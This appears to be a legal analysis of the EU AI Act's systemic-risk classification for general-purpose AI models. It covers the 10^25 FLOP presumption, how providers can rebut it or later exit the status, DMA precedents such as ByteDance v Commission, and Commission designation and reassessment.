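A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP in 2026 gets systemic-risk status automatically, even if it is far behind the best models when it is released. To avoid the status, the company that trained it has to file a rebuttal with its notification. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which models are in this position, as with several models close to the line from the French company Mistral.

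### Mistral's models near the line

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is based partly on benchmark scores. If it is too high by that method's average error, the true figure is 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the line.

Its successor, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for any one token, and only these active parameters count in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D for such "sparse" models. Large 3 would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to cross the line. Mistral's legal documentation classifies both Large 3 and Medium 3.5, from April 2026, as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. The company may have trained both models below the line, or it may use one label for both tiers. The documentation includes no compute figure or reason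 for the label, so it isn't evidence that the Commission accepted a rebuttal.

Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026, with 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, over roughly two months according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, a common figure for 16-bit arithmetic, 60 days of training comes to

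3,800 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × u ≈ u × 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP,

where u is the share of peak speed actually achieved. Mistral would have reached the line at a share of only 20%. Counting tokens makes this look less certain, because a model of this size needs about 34 trillion of them to reach 10^25 FLOP and twice as many to reach 2 × 10^25. Large 4 may well be above the line, but probably not by much.

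It is less clear that Large 4 is far behind the frontier. In a blind test of coding quality that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, annotators gave it 3.74 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for Claude Opus 5, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. But Mistral reports that Large 4 ranks among the top five models on an independent index of cybersecurity skills. Article 3(64) does not specify whether a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the best models in one area and trails them in others, and a rebuttal for Large 4 would raise that question. Since the Commission gives cyber offence as an example of systemic risk, a top score in cybersecurity would be harder to dismiss than one in reading technical drawings.

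### Estimating and notifying

A hypothetical model makes a cleaner test. Suppose a European company plans a model with 60 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company expects the model to be useful and cheap, and nowhere near the best.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company should make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts. If it concludes on 1 December 2026 that the model will cross the line, it must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 December at the latest. In the notification, it must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it arrived at that figure, including any approximations. If the estimate were below the line, the company would not have to notify the Commission, but it would have to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's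 life in case later training took the total over 10^25.

At this stage the company can still avoid the whole procedure by cutting the training data from 36 trillion tokens to 27 trillion, which lowers the total to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This would make the model somewhat weaker and leave very little room for later training below the 10^25 line, but a company that strongly wants to avoid the extra duties may prefer it to a rebuttal that might fail.

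### The evidence for a rebuttal

Article 52(2) lets the provider present its arguments "with its notification", so in practice the same two-week deadline applies to both. A company that wants to contest the status has to prepare its case before it makes the final decision to train. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the European Commission's draft and final guidelines, notes that the draft did not cover notification in detail, while the final version sets out how to contest a classification and puts the burden on the provider.

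The company can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and so, by definition, cannot present systemic risk. Or it can concede that the model has those capabilities and argue that this particular model still does not present systemic risk. For a model that trails the frontier, the first argument is the obvious one.

Under the guidelines, the company should provide whatever it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. Before training, it has to forecast them, for example with a scaling analysis, in which it trains a series of much smaller models, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its size, the amount and selection of its training data, the training techniques, the types of input and output, the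 tools it is expected to use, and how much text it can handle at once.

Some of these details matter because a scaling analysis predicts the result of pre-training much better than the effect of reinforcement learning. A forecast that leaves out the later stages of training would understate the capabilities of the model the company will sell. Expected tool use also matters, because a model that can run code and search the web can do things that the bare model can't.

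Suppose the company forecasts a score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, give or take 8 points. The record in November 2026 was 174. Even at the top of its range, the model would be 16 points behind, more than a year of progress at the recent rate. A forecast of 168 with the same margin would reach as high as 176, above the record, so it would be useless as a rebuttal.

### The Commission's decision

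The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and has to give reasons either way. Before rejecting them, it sends the company a draft decision. The company can respond to the draft and see the Commission's file, except for other parties' confidential information. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration. The company can challenge the final decision before the EU courts within two months.

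Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on a rebuttal, and the guidelines expressly rule out suspending the extra duties in the meantime. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic-risk status, so a company that did nothing while it waited has been in breach since then. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the company.

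On the wording of Article 51(2), the presumption applies once training compute "is greater than" 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical company would pass that threshold about 77% of the way through the run, or around day 69 of a 90-day run. If the Commission decides before then, the company may never come under the extra duties. Counting on this would be rash, because the guidelines also treat risk assessment as covering the model's whole life from the start of the pre-training run.

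A provider also has to expect questions from the AI Office while its rebuttal is pending, because it still counts as a provider of a systemic-risk model once its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional requests about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

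After an acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, if it learns that one will, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria.

Mistral kept training Large 4 for three weeks between the preview and the release of its weights, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). If the Commission had accepted a rebuttal based on the preview's scores, Mistral would have had to decide whether the improvement was "substantial", which the guidelines do not define. Progress by competitors does not raise this question, since it only leaves the model further behind the frontier.

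### "Manifestly calling into question"

Article 52(2) requires a rebuttal to contain "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. In paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the European Commission adds that arguments against the presumption must be "manifestly calling into question this presumption", although the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52.

It does appear in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards its users and competitors, if it passes certain thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users of a service in the EU. Under Article 3(5), the company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper despite meeting the thresholds. This wording is nearly the same as that of Article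 52(2) of the AI Act. The Commission can reject the arguments at once if they do not manifestly call the presumption into question; otherwise, it can open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tested this standard in court after the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper in September 2023. In *ByteDance v Commission* (T-1077/23), decided in July 2024, the General Court dismissed its challenge and endorsed a demanding standard, under which the company's arguments must make it highly plausible that the presumption is wrong in its case.

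ByteDance had argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China and its revenue in the EU was low. The Court found that the Commission could take the company's worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, as a sign of its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. ByteDance also argued that it had no ecosystem of linked services, that many people used rival networks alongside TikTok, and that it was a challenger to established companies such as Meta. The Court replied that TikTok had grown within a few years to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram, and had kept its position after Meta and Google launched competing short-video services. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which has final authority over the standard.

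ByteDance's argument failed mainly because the facts it cited were compatible with TikTok being as important as the presumption implied, and the evidence of TikTok's growth suggested that it was. An AI company would fail in the same way if it argued that its model is small, has few customers or comes from a start-up, because such a model can still match the best. Benchmark results well below those of the leading models are better evidence, because they directly concern the capabilities that the law presumes.

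Some companies have met this standard. In September 2023, the Commission accepted the arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without a market investigation, although all three had passed the thresholds. In February 2024, after investigations, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or three Microsoft services.

The Commission's use of the phrase is open to challenge because the two laws have different procedures. In the DMA, "manifestly" is a filter, and a case that passes it can still get a full investigation. The AI Act has no second stage, so the guidelines make a test for quick rejections the test for the final decision. A company with good but not overwhelming evidence could argue in court that the Commission is asking for more than Article 52 requires. The Commission could answer that the Act's requirement to "demonstrate" that a model presents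 no systemic risk is at least as strict.

### How a small excess gains weight

When the Commission assesses a rebuttal, it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Under the DMA's preamble, it should likewise consider how far a service exceeds the user thresholds, and TikTok was far above them. The hypothetical model is only 30% above the AI Act's line, so its compute is weak evidence of exceptional ability.

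That evidence becomes weaker as the frontier moves. In March 2023, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would have had more than half of GPT-4's estimated compute and could reasonably have been expected to be among the best in the world. GPT-6 Astra used roughly 70 times as much compute as this hypothetical model, so in 2026 a figure just above the line is very weak evidence of whether a model is at the frontier.

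Low compute alone doesn't show that a model is behind the frontier, though. A company with unusually good methods could in principle build a leading model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, since OpenAI's o1-mini was near the frontier in 2024 and probably used even less. The small excess makes poor benchmark results easier for the Commission to believe, but the provider still needs to present those results.

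### The word "exceptionally"

The Commission could object that Article 52(2) allows rebuttals only "exceptionally" and only because of a model's "specific characteristics". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the line within months. If most of them trail the frontier, doing so is not exceptional. On this view, the Commission should amend an outdated threshold under Article 51(3) rather than correct for it in decisions on individual models.

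This is a good reply to a company that argues only that the line is too low, because that argument applies equally to every model near the line. It is less convincing against a company that submits test results for its own model. A model's capabilities are surely among its specific characteristics, and the guidelines accept a lack of high-impact capabilities as a ground for rebuttal. Article 52 does not limit how many models may qualify. If the word "exceptionally" imposed such a limit, a weak model's chances of qualifying would depend on how many other weak models there were, which has nothing to do with the risk it presents.

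In practice, the word probably has more effect on how closely the Commission examines the evidence than on which arguments it will consider. The company should base its case on the gap between its model and the leading ones, and mention the threshold's age only as background.

### Safety measures and refusals

Under the guidelines, a company cannot use its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, as a ground for rebuttal. In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even with safeguards in place, and its provider has to keep assessing and reducing those risks. The safeguards do count towards the provider's duty to mitigate risk.

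The exclusion matters little for a model that really is behind the frontier, because the company's case doesn't depend on safeguards. But it does affect which test results the company can use. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software flaw, the highest result of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. A low score caused by refusals is not evidence of low capability, so a company filing a rebuttal should test a version of its model that does not refuse.

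Filtered training data is a harder case. If a company removes texts about dangerous pathogens before training, the model may never learn the subject. This is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capabilities. A company could reasonably rely on the resulting low scores, provided they stay low when others try to teach the model the missing material. Anyone with enough computing power can try this if the model's weights are open.

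### Unreliable benchmarks

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is run. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57% with one set of tools, but Franzen found that the live leaderboard showed different results when it selected each model's best published configuration. A company that wants its model to look weak could choose a setup that lowers its score and report the result truthfully. Forecasts leave even more room for choice, since the company decides which small models to train and which curve to fit.

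Because the burden of proof is on the provider, doubts about the tests count against it. The provider can best reduce those doubts by reporting many benchmarks, using the setup that gives the highest score, and letting an outside body repeat the tests. The Commission will probably also read the provider's advertising, and a company that tells customers its model rivals the leaders will struggle to argue the opposite. Mistral's chief scientist told Franzen that Large 4 was "at the frontier of open weight models". That claim would not defeat a rebuttal, because the best open models can still be well behind the best closed ones.

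### No known rebuttals

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any provider filing a rebuttal, or of the Commission accepting or refusing one. There may still have been some, because the Commission addresses its decision to the provider, and the public list required by Article 52(6) covers only models with systemic-risk status, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model could be absent from such a list because the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, because the model was below the line, or because its provider had never notified the Commission about it.

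## A model overtaken after launch

A company can file a rebuttal only with its notification, which helps if its model is weak from the start but not if the model is among the best at that point. Article 52 sets out no way for a model to leave the upper tier after others overtake it. This gap affects more models every year, as those notified since August 2025 grow older.

### What Article 52 leaves out

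A provider must submit any rebuttal with its notification, and only providers of designated models can request a reassessment under Article 52(5). Neither procedure fits a model that was correctly classified at notification but has since fallen behind the frontier.

The guidelines describe a classified model as "no longer classified" only when the European Commission accepts the arguments submitted with the notification. They require a new notification if the facts behind that acceptance change. They have no equivalent rule for later changes in a model's favor when the Commission rejected the provider's arguments or the provider never made any.

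The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that providers should submit through its secure platform, including notifications, incident reports, safety documents under the code of practice and requests for reassessment under Article 52(5). The list has no entry for a classified model that is no longer at the frontier.

As a result, providers have to make their case when their evidence is weakest and may consist only of forecasts. Two years later, benchmark results could show how far the model trails the best ones, but the Act provides no procedure for submitting them.

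### Arguments that the status persists

Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk "if it meets" one of two conditions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this status and its duties begin "from the moment" the model meets a condition and have no end date. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption of high-impact capabilities doesn't expire either.

The extra duties are also meant to continue throughout a model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines covers its "development, market availability, and use". Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take measures throughout this period. Recital 115 extends cybersecurity protection over the same period. The Commission expects both ongoing measures and more thorough reviews, at regular intervals and before key decisions. If a model lost its status when a competitor released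 its next model, this work would often end while customers were still using the older one.

Another argument is that the Act gives designated models an exit but doesn't give classified models one, and courts often infer that such differences are intentional. The exit for designated models, in Article 52(5), includes a six-month waiting period and a standard of evidence. Legislators could have added one for classified models when they amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but they left Article 52 unchanged. This later omission is weaker evidence of intent, because the amendments were "targeted" and largely a response to delays in preparing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

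Permanent systemic-risk status would also make the law more predictable. If a model could lose that status at any time, its provider would have to follow rivals' releases to know its own duties. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive and argues that systemic risk is already a "continuously shifting category". Permanent status would at least settle each model's position once it had been classified.

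### Arguments that the status lapses

The argument that an overtaken model loses its systemic-risk status starts from the definition. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and on the rolling reading an overtaken model no longer has them. The European Commission also accepts that a provider can rebut the classification by showing that its model lacks these capabilities, because systemic risk is "specific to" them. If this reasoning is valid on the day of notification, it seems equally valid two years later.

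The words "specific to" can bear more than one meaning, however. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three:

- The category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must exist only in the most advanced models. Hardly any risk would then qualify, since older models present the same categories.
- The level of risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity, must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
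- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too. Text generation would be enough, so false information and large-scale discrimination could count.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad third meaning but conclude that the second prevails, because the guidelines and the code of practice both treat high-impact capabilities as more advanced than ordinary text generation. Under the second meaning, an overtaken model can stop qualifying as a model with systemic risk without changing. Suppose it gives a would-be bioterrorist some help, and newer models give much more. The additional danger is now specific to the newer models. The old model's remaining risk may be serious, but it isn't systemic risk as the Act defines it.

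Supporters of lapse also reply that the lifecycle duties determine what a provider of a systemic-risk model must do and for how long, but not whether the model keeps that status. They explain the Act's silence on how a classification ends by comparing it with designation. A designation is a decision, so removing it takes another decision, and Article 52(5) sets out the procedure. Legislators may have assumed that a classification needed no such procedure because it arises by operation of law and would end the same way.

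Two general principles of EU law also support an exit from systemic-risk status. One is proportionality, which requires that a burden go no further than its purpose needs. Carey criticizes the Act as disproportionate because it divides models into just two groups, with or without systemic risk, instead of grading them. The Commission could reply that the guidelines already require safety measures to be proportionate, so the provider of an old model may have less to do even if the model keeps the status.

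The equal-treatment objection is harder to answer. If two models have the same capabilities and are both well behind the frontier, but one was designated in 2026 under the Annex XIII criteria and the other was classified that year because of its training compute, only the provider of the designated model can request a reassessment. The Commission could argue that the difference is justified because several Annex XIII criteria, such as the number of users, can go down, whereas training compute can't. But a model's position relative to the frontier can also go down, and the compute threshold is meant to indicate that position.

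Even if the status were allowed to lapse, the Commission could designate an old model that millions of people still use, because Recital 111 treats a significant impact on the EU market "due to its reach" as a separate ground for systemic risk.

The definition makes permanent systemic-risk status difficult to defend, but automatic lapse is no better for a model above 10^25 FLOP. A company can't keep such a model out of the systemic-risk category based on its own test results alone. It has to persuade the Commission first, so it would be odd if it could later remove the model on its own judgment. The better view is that the status continues until the Commission decides otherwise, and that the Commission has to consider a well-supported request to end it. Automatic lapse is easier to accept for a capable model below the threshold, because there is no presumption to overcome.

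### Asking the Commission

The simplest step for a provider is to submit its arguments late. The Commission could refuse to consider them, since Article 52(2) ties them to the notification, or it could examine them with better evidence than it would have in an ordinary rebuttal. A provider whose original rebuttal failed is in a slightly stronger position than one that never filed. The Commission has already addressed a decision to it, and EU courts accept that substantial new facts can justify asking an institution to re-examine a final decision.

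A provider could also try to create an opportunity for a new notification. This looked possible in April 2025, when the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed that a company's own modifications could turn its model into a "distinct model". The Commission would have presumed that a modified systemic-risk model was distinct if the modification used more than a third of the compute threshold (roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated training compute). A provider could have retrained an old model on that scale, notified the Commission of the result as a distinct model and attached its arguments.

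The final guidelines dropped this idea, so only a new large pre-training run by the provider creates a new model, and that doesn't change the old model's status.

If a company modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute, the European Commission regards the company as the provider of a new model. The company must then notify the Commission, and Article 52(2) lets it submit arguments against systemic-risk status with the notification. A customer that heavily retrains an overtaken model can therefore contest the status of its own version, an option the original developer lacks for the original model.

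The Commission could solve the problem by explaining in its guidelines how a model can lose systemic-risk status. It has promised to review the guidelines in light of practical experience. Procedural rules for general-purpose models were among its priorities for this year, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. However, the implementing acts announced in the guidelines concern model evaluations and fines, so they are not an obvious place for rules on losing that status.

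### Going to court

If the Commission refuses or ignores a request, the provider can go to the EU courts. Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can seek the annulment of a decision addressed to it (Article 263) or complain that an institution has unlawfully failed to act (Article 265).

Suppose a provider sends the Commission benchmark results on 1 February 2027 and asks for a decision that its model no longer has systemic-risk status. Under Article 265, the Commission has two months to define its position. If it has not done so by 1 April, the provider has a further two months, until 1 June, to bring an action for failure to act before the General Court. If the Commission replies, even with a refusal, the provider can no longer bring that action, but it has two months to challenge a refusal under Article 263.

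An institution fails to act only if it had a duty to act, and Article 52 contains no duty to decide on such a request. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (247/87), the Court of Justice ruled in 1989 that a banana trader could not sue the Commission for failing to take France to court, because the Commission had discretion over whether to do so. The provider cannot easily avoid this problem by waiting for a refusal, because a company can generally challenge a refusal only if it could have challenged the decision it asked for. The Commission could also argue that its refusal letter changed nothing, since the model's status follows from the Act itself.

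The provider's best reply may be that the Commission "shall" publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date under Article 52(6), and a list that includes a model without that status is not up to date. This argument doesn't prove that the model has lost its status, but it relies on a mandatory duty, and the Court could hardly rule on it without deciding whether a classified model can lose its status.

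If the provider wins, the Court can annul the refusal or declare that the Commission failed to act, but it cannot reclassify the model. The Commission then has to take the measures needed to comply. Bringing the case does not suspend the extra duties, so the provider may have to fulfill them for most of the model's remaining commercial life while it waits.

A bolder company could stop performing the extra duties and raise the argument in its defense if the Commission fined it. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can cancel or reduce them as well as review their legality. This route guarantees a decision that the company can challenge. But the fine could reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is a lot to risk on testing a legal theory about a product the company has already replaced.

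### Taking the model off the market

Withdrawal is the most reliable option for ending the systemic-risk status of a model that runs only on its provider's servers. Once nobody can use the model, little risk remains to assess. The Act doesn't expressly provide that withdrawal ends the status, but the lifecycle in the guidelines consists of development, market availability and use, and a retired model is in none of these stages.

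The provider has to withdraw the model completely. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market even if a company uses it only internally, as long as that use is essential for a product or service it provides to others. A provider that closes public access but keeps running the old model behind a newer product may therefore still have the extra duties. The same is true if customers have copies on their own infrastructure. A provider that leaves only the EU market should also clearly exclude use there, since another company could otherwise build the model into a product and sell it in the EU. Someone could also steal the weights as long as the provider stores them, which is a reason to keep protecting them or delete them.

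Withdrawing the old model solves the provider's legal problem but burdens its customers, some of whom will have built products around the model and tested them thoroughly. If the cost of the extra duties leads a provider to retire a cheap, well-understood model early, these customers have to move to a newer one, which may be more capable and so more dangerous.

### Released weights

A provider cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Anyone who downloaded the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the 10^25 FLOP line, can keep running and copying the model whatever Meta does. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing the model on the market, and a model's lifecycle includes its use. On a literal reading, Meta's lifecycle duties could last as long as anyone uses the model.

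Many of those duties would have little practical effect. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless after publication, and Recital 115 requires protection along the lifecycle only "if appropriate". Meta can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. It can still test the model for newly discovered dangers, follow up on incident reports and warn users. The Commission may order a provider to recall a model, but recalling this one would remove only the official download.

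Most modified versions have no other provider who could take over these duties, because ordinary fine-tuning uses far too little compute to make a company the provider of the modified model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a company would have to use more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Losing the status would also help some open-source developers more than other providers. Besides shedding the extra duties for systemic-risk models, they could claim the open-source exemption from some basic duties, such as technical documentation. Meta probably couldn't claim this exemption for Llama 3.1, because the model's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate license. The European Commission gives limits based on user numbers as an example of terms that disqualify a license.

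### Models launched before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments left this deadline in place, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows. The same article exempts most older high-risk AI systems unless their design changes significantly after a set date. General-purpose models get only extra time, so legislators evidently wanted the rules to reach older ones. However, the deadline applies to every general-purpose model, including those with only the basic duties, so it doesn't show that legislators wanted old models to keep systemic-risk status.

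The postponement may give older models a way out of systemic-risk status that newer ones lack. If notification can also wait until August 2027, the provider can submit its arguments then, and the European Commission will compare the model with the best ones "at the time of notification". The Commission seems to accept the delay, since in its guidelines it expected notification within two weeks of 2 August 2025 for models already trained, in training or planned, but only if their providers meant to launch them after that date.

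The table compares two hypothetical models, each trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and matching the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at launch. It assumes that the highest score keeps rising by 14 points a year.

| Date | Model A, launched June 2025 | Model B, launched December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply, but A's provider has two more years | B is in training, and its provider must notify by 16 August |
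| December 2025 | 7 points behind | Launches at the frontier with the extra duties in force |
| 2 August 2026 | 16 points behind | 9 points behind; the Commission can now fine B's provider |
| December 2026 | 21 points behind | 14 points behind |
| 2 August 2027 | 30 points behind; last day to notify, with a rebuttal | 23 points behind; no procedure for a rebuttal |
| February 2028 | Out of the upper tier if the Commission accepted the rebuttal | 30 points behind and still classified, unless the Commission agrees to an exit |

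In February 2028, Model B is as far behind the frontier as Model A was when its provider filed the rebuttal. The only relevant difference is that one was launched before August 2025 and the other after. This is probably the clearest example of unequal treatment a provider could put before a court.

The cut-off date can also have the odd effect of giving the developer of a larger model more time to comply than the developer of a smaller one. xAI released Grok 4, which had one of the largest known training runs, in July 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. A company that launched a model a month later had to comply from the start, even if it used a tenth as much training compute.

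A provider can keep developing an old model without losing the extra time, because the guidelines apply Article 111(3) to the model's whole lifecycle. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that when another company modifies a model, both versions have until 2027 to comply if both were on the market before 2 August 2025, and neither gets the extra time if both came later. If only the modified model came later, and the changes were large enough to make it a new model, the guidelines suggest that its provider must comply immediately.

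### Whether an overtaken model is less dangerous

Hacker and colleagues object to any rule that removes a model from the upper tier because other models have improved. They call this the "moving target problem", since formerly leading models lose their status even though their risks and uses haven't changed. For example, a model that could help someone plan an attack in 2025 can still do so in 2027.

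They also point out that models far from the frontier already cause serious harm, such as image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures of others. Some problems are worse in older models. Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found false information in 40% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4. Under a relative definition, the older model's higher error rate counts against treating false information as a systemic risk, because the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. An older model can also become more dangerous if its developer moves safety staff to newer products and stops fixing the old model's weaknesses.

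The European Commission has taken the other side, at least in its early questions and answers on general-purpose models, where it expected the set of systemic-risk models to change as society adapts. Hobbhahn and colleagues likewise accept that models will drop out of the set when a regulator updates the required capability level. On this view, a model should be judged by how much danger it adds to a world that already contains stronger ones. Defenders will have prepared for what the old model can do, and a criminal with access to a better model has no reason to use the old one.

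This is more convincing for some types of risk than for others. Software companies can use newer models to fix the flaws an old one can find. Protection against biological weapons improves much more slowly, because it depends on vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles. An old model's ability to help with such a weapon could therefore remain dangerous long after its programming skills have become ordinary.

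The risk from an old model also depends on which other models an attacker can use. The best models usually run on their developers' servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and the developer can block an account. An attacker may get more help from an older model with published weights, after removing its safeguards. An old model should therefore be compared with the best model the attacker can get help from, which may be well behind the frontier. This makes the argument for letting systemic-risk status lapse stronger for an old model that its provider still controls than for one with published weights.

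The two sides are closer on how to use limited supervisory capacity. Hacker and colleagues consider it legitimate to restrict the extra duties to certain models to concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of systemic risk. The criteria could include compute, benchmark results, the provider's size or release after a certain date. They want the Act to separate this choice from the definition of systemic risk, so that legislators could release an old model's provider from the extra duties without implying that the model had become safe. The current text doesn't, so a provider that wants to remove an overtaken model from the upper tier has to argue that the model no longer presents systemic risk at all.

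## A model designated by the Commission

Article 52(5) is the only provision of the Act that expressly lets a model lose systemic-risk status because of later events, and it covers only designated models. It gives the provider a right to ask for a reassessment, but leaves the European Commission considerable freedom in how it responds. A widely used model could also stay designated long after falling behind the frontier, because the designation criteria include its number of users.

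### How the Commission designates a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which it appointed in June 2026. The panel adopts alerts by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If the panel needs more information first, a third of its members can authorize a request for the Commission to obtain documents from the provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

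Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after any alert. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Before it decides, it can request information from the provider or evaluate the model, once it has informed the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

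The decision rests on Annex XIII, which contains seven criteria in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, or indications of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type;
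- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can access;
- a high impact on the EU market due to the model's reach, which the law presumes once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model need not meet all of them. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The Commission can also designate strong models below the compute threshold, and OpenAI's o1-mini was probably such a model in 2024.

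### What the provider has to submit

Reassessment starts with a "reasoned request" from the provider. A designation has no expiry date and the Act requires no periodic review, so a provider that never asks may stay under the extra duties indefinitely. Article 52 does not require the Commission to consider withdrawing a designation without a request, though it does not prevent the Commission from doing so.

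The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Act doesn't define these words. "Objective" presumably means that others can check the reasons, as they can with benchmark results from an outside laboratory. "Detailed" seems to exclude a general claim that newer models have surpassed the designated one.

The word "new" limits a reassessment to what has changed since the designation, so a provider cannot use one to argue that the Commission was wrong from the start. To make that argument, it has to challenge the designation before the General Court within two months, and the Court will judge the decision on the facts that existed when the Commission took it.

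### When the provider can ask, and what the Commission must do

The provider can first request a reassessment six months after the designation. The Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess" the model, according to the consolidated text published by the European Commission, so it must consider the request but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again.

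Suppose the Commission designates a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose also, as in the table, that the record keeps rising by 14 points a year.

| Date | Event | Points behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission informs the provider of the designation, and the extra duties begin | 0 |
| 1 September 2027 | Earliest date for a first request | 7 |
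| 1 December 2027 | The Commission completes a reassessment and refuses to end the designation | 10.5 |
| 1 June 2028 | Earliest date for the next request | 17.5 |

The Commission took three months in this example, but Article 52(5) sets it no deadline. If it had taken a year, it would have refused on 1 September 2028, and the provider could not have asked again until 1 March 2029. A slow refusal also delays the provider's next request, because the second waiting period starts only when the Commission decides. The extra duties continue in the meantime.

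If the Commission does not answer a provider's request for reassessment, the provider could bring an action for failure to act. It would have a stronger case than a provider whose model is classified but not designated, because the Commission must take a designated provider's request into account. The Court could probably make the Commission answer, but it is much less likely to order a reassessment, which Article 52(5) leaves to the Commission's discretion.

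The second waiting period applies only if the Commission keeps the designation "following its reassessment". If the Commission declines to reassess the model, the provider can apparently submit another request the next day. It could repeat its earlier reasons, since they only need to be new compared with the original designation. The Commission could reject a repeat request just as quickly, so this gap in the wording mainly helps a provider that has obtained better evidence.

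### Whether progress by competitors is a new reason

A provider whose model has not changed will want to cite the release of better models as a reason for reassessment. The Commission could object that this reason is not really new, because everyone already expected better models when the Commission designated this one. It could add that if ordinary progress were enough, every provider could request reassessment after six months.

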